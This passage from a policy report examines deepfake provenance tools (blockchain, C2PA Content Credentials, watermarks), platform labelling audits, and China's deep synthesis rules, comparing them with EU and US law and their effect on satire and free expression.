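Floridi's other tool, the blockchain, avoids guessing from traces. It is a list of entries stored in copies on many computers. Each new batch of entries contains a hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents of the previous batch. If someone alters an old entry, the hash of its batch changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next batch, and the other copies reveal the alteration. To register a photograph, its owner computes a hash of the file and enters it with a statement of where the picture came from. Years later, a buyer can compute the hash again and compare it with the entry.

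A match proves that this exact file existed when the owner registered it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the owner's statement was true. Van Meegeren could have registered each of his "Vermeers" on the day he finished it, and the blockchain would have preserved his false attribution. The registration date would not have exposed him, because the genuine Vermeers would also have been registered centuries after they were painted. Floridi sensibly reserved this tool for new artefacts, whose history someone can record from the beginning.

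Rini told Boag that interest in blockchains for this purpose seemed to have faded, partly because registering every video in the world would need so much computing. The media and technology industries have put more effort into what Floridi might call "a similar solution". The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for records called Content Credentials. These records usually travel with the file and need no shared ledger.

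*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a file's origin can be recorded and checked. A camera or program writes a manifest, a set of statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. It ties the manifest to the file cryptographically and signs it with a secret key, and a certificate identifies whose key it is. The recipient's software can then check the signature and whether the file still matches the manifest. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this function in October 2023.

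Such a record fits Floridi's concept better than a detector does, because it can cover both source and process. A manifest for the Kennedy recording could list the archive that holds the speech and record that software produced the voice. This is roughly what he meant by a "genuine ectype", one that can be proved to be what its maker claims.

But the signature authenticates the recording, not the scene it shows. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, state that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". They wrote their study for Microsoft, one of the coalition's founders, so they had no obvious motive to understate the standard's value. Habgood-Coote recounts that film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles during the Spanish-American War of 1898. A modern camera would have correctly signed that footage as an unedited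 recording, even though the battles were staged.

The technical guarantee is even narrower. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications guarantee only that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. Other parts fall into an "exclusion range" that the guarantee does not cover. The standard is also voluntary, and files often lose their credentials before they reach the viewer. Most genuine pictures have no credentials, so their absence is not evidence that a picture is fake.

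Invisible watermarks can help when a file's record, or manifest, goes missing. An encoder makes slight changes to the image or sound that people do not notice, and a decoder can often still detect them after someone has altered the file. The watermark may carry only an identifying number, but this can be enough to retrieve the full manifest from a database. Young and colleagues consider combining a signed manifest with a watermark the most promising approach. They also warn that attackers can make genuine material appear synthetic and synthetic material appear genuine, and they advise showing the public only high-confidence results. Ordinary offline cameras cannot supply such results unless manufacturers build secure hardware into them.

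### Whether platforms keep and show the records

A record helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them the result. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on a test in which it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and again found the labelling inconsistent. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that YouTube labelled about half of these uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

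One cause is that companies do not read each other's marks. Meta's image generator marks its images with a metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC notes that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. It concludes that those three platforms were not checking the field.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own test in September 2026 with files from ten popular AI tools. Of the 17 files, 15 carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads:

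| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

This looks like progress, particularly on Instagram, although the audits used different tools and the latest one was small. But when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new signal when it labelled a post. A person who downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass it on without any of these signals.

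The same researchers also looked at posts by other people, where nobody had made sure the signals were intact. Of the 43 deepfakes they found with the search terms about public affairs, 14 carried a platform's label. The true share could be higher or lower, because the researchers had to identify the fakes by eye. They saw no clear sign of AI in five posts that platforms had labelled as AI-generated.

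Law may improve these figures. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, with a four-month extension for systems already on the market. China and California have also passed laws on marking. But the European duty to disclose deepfakes visibly does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, who post much of what appears on social media. Platforms have a separate, less definite responsibility under the Digital Services Act, which lists labels as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks to society.

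Better labelling could also mislead people. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite some studies in which labels helped viewers recognise AI material, and others in which labels made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If viewers come to expect a label on all AI content, they will be more likely to believe a fake without one.

Viewers might instead come to trust only footage with a signed history, and could then dismiss important evidence that lacks one. Rini gives the example of police violence, which bystanders have often filmed on their phones. Their videos persuaded many people of something they had not wanted to believe. She expects courts to demand a digital chain of custody, which documents who recorded a file and who has had access to it since, and she doubts that ordinary witnesses will be able to provide one. She also fears that a government or company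 could gain control over which recordings count as trustworthy. Content Credentials already raise that problem in a small way, because the tools that check them rely on lists of trusted signers, and somebody has to decide who belongs on those lists.

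## China's deep synthesis rules: social stability and its cost

Rini feared that a government might gain control over which recordings count as trustworthy. Chinese law already requires companies to label synthetic media, verify their users' identities and review what those users make. This report's account of Hine and Floridi's views on the draft rules relies on their commentary's abstract. The abstract does not specify which online freedoms are at risk, but the draft's articles make this fairly clear.

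### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

Chinese regulators took up deepfakes after two controversies about entertainment. As Sheehan (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, in February 2019 a user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television series with one actress's face replaced by another's. The clip went viral, and the user removed it within two days and apologised. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee proposed amending the civil code to ban violations of a person's likeness rights by "information technology fabrication". That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people worried about privacy and misinformation.

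The first rules on synthetic recordings followed in November 2019 and took effect on 1 January 2020. They banned the use of deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on inauthentic audio and video, but did not define "conspicuous". Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to Zao. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee included deepfakes in its five-year legislative plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the Draft Provisions on 28 January 2022.

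In a May 2020 report, the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfake" and warned against regulating too hastily. The regulator adopted the term and defined it broadly enough to include chatbots and photo restoration. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired, because describing so many harmless uses of the technology may have encouraged the regulator to cover them all.

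### Protection and control in the draft

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), an English translation of the draft, also reproduces the regulator's explanatory note in Chinese. In the note, the regulator justifies the rules partly on the grounds that criminals use deep synthesis to damage reputations and to impersonate people for fraud, which harms the public and may even endanger national security and social stability. The regulator also presents the draft as a way to carry out the Central Committee's decisions.

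Three of the articles mainly protect people. Under Article 12, a company whose tools significantly edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the people concerned and obtain their separate consent. The company does not have to check that those people agreed, so the rule is weaker than it may sound. Article 13 requires hidden marks and stored logs, so that the company can recognise and trace what its users have made. Article 14 requires prominent labels on synthetic speech, swapped faces and several other kinds of content, including text that imitates a human writer.

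Other articles serve political control. Article 4 requires companies and users to keep to the "correct political direction". Article 6 bans false information and material that incites subversion or harms social stability. Article 9 requires companies to verify their users' real identities, and Article 10 requires them to review both users' inputs and the tool's outputs. If a company finds that someone has used deep synthesis to spread false information, Article 17 requires it to "dispel rumors" and file the details with the authorities.

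The two groups overlap. Article 6 also bans pornography and violations of people's reputation, privacy and image rights, and companies would have to enforce those bans through the same reviews. The hidden marks also serve both purposes. Floridi wanted records that connect an artefact to its source and process, but the authorities can also combine the Chinese marks with logs and verified identities to trace the person who made it. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic video would want them to find its maker, and an official mocked in a video might want the same.

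Hine and Floridi were therefore broadly right that the draft would make platforms more responsible for social stability, although most of these duties apply to companies that provide the tools. From 1 March 2022, separate rules on algorithms also required services that recommend content to label unlabelled synthetic material. The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for many breaches. The maximum, about $14,500 at 2026 exchange rates, would be a small sum for a large company. But the authorities could also order a company to suspend the service involved until it had corrected the problem, which gives it a much stronger reason to reject doubtful material.

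### A satirical face swap

Suppose a designer wants to mock a mayor's spending on a new office building. She uses an app to put his face on a greedy magistrate in a costume drama, and labels the clip a joke in the caption.

The company must verify her identity before she can publish through the service. When she edits the mayor's face, it must prompt her to notify him and get his consent, which he is unlikely to give. The draft allows for exceptions in other laws but has none of its own for satire. The company must then review her source material and the finished clip. It could object that the clip violates the mayor's image rights, damages his reputation, contains false information or harms social stability. Article 4 also requires the correct "public opinion orientation", and a joke about official spending might not meet that requirement even if everything it implied was true.

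If the clip passes, the company adds a hidden mark and a prominent label and keeps a log. If it later decides that the clip spreads false information, it must publish a correction and file the details with the authorities. It can also restrict or close her account. She can appeal, but only to the company that made the decision.

Labelling a clip addresses the concern that viewers might take it for real, but a correctly labelled clip can still break Articles 4, 6 and 12. Prohibiting such clips is the draft's clearest restriction on freedom, and it is not needed to prevent deception. Reviewing users' inputs restricts freedom further, because the company may refuse to make a clip before anyone has published anything.

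The consent rule presents a harder choice because it would help protect actresses from pornographic face swaps but would also let mayors block deepfakes that ridicule them. A legislature could avoid this problem by exempting satire of public officials. The draft contained no such exemption, although it listed in detail the technologies it covered.

### What changed in the final text

The regulator issued the Final Provisions on 25 November 2022, jointly with the ministries for industry and public security. The translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) shows several substantial changes:

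| Subject | Draft Provisions | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | On every listed kind of content | Only where content might confuse or mislead the public (Article 17) |
| Removing labels | No specific ban | Banned for everyone (Article 18) |
| Falsehood | Ban on "false information" | Ban on "fake news" (Article 6) |
| Political direction | Applies to companies and users | Applies to the provision of services (Article 4) |
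| Reminder about consent | For tools that significantly edit faces or voices | For any tool that edits them (Article 14) |
| Illegal or undesirable material | Companies must deal with it | Companies must also report it to the authorities (Article 10) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for many breaches | No fixed amounts; other laws apply (Article 22) |

Some of these changes favour the designer. Her clip may not need a visible label if nobody could mistake it for a real recording. The article on political direction no longer mentions users, and the ban on fake news is narrower than the ban on false information, although companies must still correct and report false information.

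Other changes make her position worse. The Final Provisions prohibit harming "the image of the nation" and widen the duty to report. According to Oxford Martin School's *China's Deepfake Regulations* (2023), the announcement of a lecture by the law professor Mimi Zou, the authorities have wide latitude to interpret what counts as fake news or a threat to national security. The final text's milder labelling rules therefore do not make political satire any safer.

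### The labelling measures of 2025

The Final Provisions required hidden marks and visible labels but gave little detail about either. New measures, in force since 1 September 2025, supply that detail and apply to any text, image, sound, video or virtual scene generated or synthesised with AI. AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), defines explicit labels as those that people can clearly perceive, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. Implicit labels are information in the file's data that people do not easily notice. They must identify the company that provided the service and include a reference number for the content.

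All AI-generated content must carry an implicit label, and content that might mislead the public must also carry an explicit one. A user can ask for a copy without an explicit label if the company explains her responsibilities in its service agreement and keeps a log for at least six months. The file must keep its implicit label, and she must still declare the content as AI-generated when she posts it. Nobody may maliciously remove labels or provide tools for doing so.

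Social platforms must check each file and add a notice that reflects the strength of the evidence. The notice describes the content as synthetic if the file has an implicit label, possibly synthetic if only the user has declared it, and suspected synthetic if the platform has only found traces of AI. In all three cases, the platform must also add its own information to the file. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain detection, and it addresses the problem of signals disappearing when people download a clip and post it elsewhere.

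### How well the labels work

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, found mixed results after almost ten months. The companies that make AI tools generally label their output, but they also have commercial reasons to offer versions without visible watermarks. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' work but not on premium subscribers'. The company's overseas service, Seedance 2.0, omits the watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer tools for removing watermarks, and taking a screenshot of a picture removes its implicit label.

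Unlabelled videos therefore persist. In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many on the social platform Rednote. In early June, after a new enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat. These observations don't show how much unlabelled material gets through.

One campaign by China's internet regulator reportedly cleared 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so the campaign cleared about one item for every 8,000 videos uploaded. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because most of the uploads may not have needed a label and the 960,000 items included other kinds of violation.

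Platforms also wrongly flag human work. Rednote and Weibo users complain that the platforms label posts they wrote themselves as AI-generated when the posts follow popular templates. The problem is common enough among digital artists that some now draw on livestreams to prove they made their pictures. These mistakes hinder expression for reasons unrelated to politics. Qian points out that they also undermine the labels, because they give the people affected a reason to learn how to evade detection.

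Qian concludes that the authorities try to keep violations within a tolerable range rather than eliminate them, and use periodic campaigns to remind everyone that they are watching. The police run separate campaigns against people who use AI to spread fake news, issuing warnings, summonses and penalties. A designer in China therefore cannot infer from all the unlabelled videos online that her own clip is safe. Loose enforcement lets the authorities choose whom to pursue, and vague rules make this easier.

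### Who wanted the rules

The commentary's title calls the rules a tool for social stability. Sheehan gives reasons to doubt that stability was their only purpose. He found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did much to shape China's AI regulations, and that Xi Jinping and other top leaders were not their main authors. Regulators may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Public anger over face swaps was largely about privacy and likeness. But Sheehan also traces the initial impulse for the rules to the Party's long-standing concerns about online content.

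Chen and Xu (2025) go further in *State, society, and market*, arguing that English-language scholarship tends to explain everything China does online as a means of keeping the regime in power, and ignores what does not fit. One of their examples is the rule against "undesirable" content, which the Final Provisions cover alongside illegal content. The law lists eight specific categories, including discrimination, gore and vulgarity, and there is no obvious authoritarian motive for restricting most of them. Regulators also act against exaggerated headlines, even patriotic ones. In 2016 Beijing's internet authority penalised a news agency for claiming in a headline that China would be an unrivalled cyber power by 2050.

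Chen and Xu's most striking case involved a hoax, not a deepfake. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers said that a restaurant worker in Paris had given her a Chinese pupil's lost homework. Journalists and internet users checked schools with the name she gave and found no such pupil. She admitted staging the story, the police penalised her for spreading rumours, and the major platforms permanently closed her accounts, which had earned an estimated 20 million yuan or more a year. Chen and Xu attribute this severity to a broad social dislike of falsehood and to advertisers who avoid people they cannot trust.

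They make a good case that these rules have several sources of support. But popular rules can still take away a lot of freedom. The homework case is a bad sign for satirists, because the police stepped in over a harmless invention. Chen and Xu also chose to study child protection and content regulation, and say that politically sensitive areas need separate research, so their evidence tells us little about how the authorities would treat the clip of the mayor.

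Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues for seeing such rules as a means of control. It examines a draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published in January 2026. The bill would strengthen real-name registration, with repeated identity checks on accounts with abnormal activity, and would require companies to report AI-generated "rumors" to the police and other authorities. Serious violations could bring fines of up to five million yuan and 15 days' detention. The authorities could also bar people from leaving the country for up to three years after their punishment. Human Rights Watch accepts that the bill addresses genuine crimes such as fraud, but argues that vague offences such as "disseminating false information" would let the government punish legitimate speech.

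This evidence is indirect, since the organisation was criticising a proposed law and not the deep synthesis rules. Still, the bill shows how rules against deception can become part of a wider system of surveillance. Hine and Floridi concluded that the Party is protecting itself against new technologies. The bill suggests that they were right, but that the Party is relying largely on old methods. Real-name registration and vague bans on harmful content were already part of Chinese internet law, and the Draft Provisions extended them to new tools.

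### Whether China is still ahead

Hine and Floridi were right that China was ahead in 2022, at least in timing. Its first labelling rules had already been in force for two and a half years, while the main labelling duties in the European Union's AI Act did not apply until August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

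China's rules also apply a single set of duties to more kinds of content than the EU's AI Act does. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, quote the Act's definition, which covers images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, but not text. Under the Act, companies must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, but the text needs a visible notice only when someone publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no notice if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

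Meding and Sorge also found the boundaries of the European rules unclear. The marking duty exempts "standard editing", and they asked whether that includes Google's Best Take, which replaces faces in a group photograph with better ones from other shots. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 settle some questions. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* (2026), a client note from the law firm Paul Weiss, they exempt grammar checks, format conversion and minor cropping, and confirm that a film actor digitally made to look younger can count as a deepfake.

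Europe has moved ahead in other respects. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code by the end of July. The code commits AI companies to mark most content in at least two ways and to give the public a tool for detecting it. Its provisions on detection mention error rates and false alarms but set no limits. Qian notes that China has no binding standard for how well platforms must detect AI content.

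In Europe, the designer's clip would not count as a deepfake under the AI Act if nobody could take it for real. Even if it did count, she would not have to label it, because she is a private individual, and a professional satirist could disclose the use of AI in a way that did not spoil the joke. The transparency rules do not require the mayor's consent, verification of the designer's identity or a political review. Europe's system shows that a government can require labels without adopting the parts of China's system that restrict freedom most.

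The European labelling rules do less for people depicted without their consent, because labels mainly help viewers. A separate ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent addresses part of that gap. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The United States has concentrated on those victims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. China's deep synthesis rules require companies to handle complaints promptly but set no such deadline. The IAPP's *Take It Down Act* (2026) adds that almost every US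 state has its own criminal rules on deepfakes.

Congress has been slower to go beyond intimate images or to let victims sue. A bill that would make platforms remove other unauthorised deepfakes passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue anyone who makes or distributes them, passed the Senate in January 2026. It was still stalled in the House in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).
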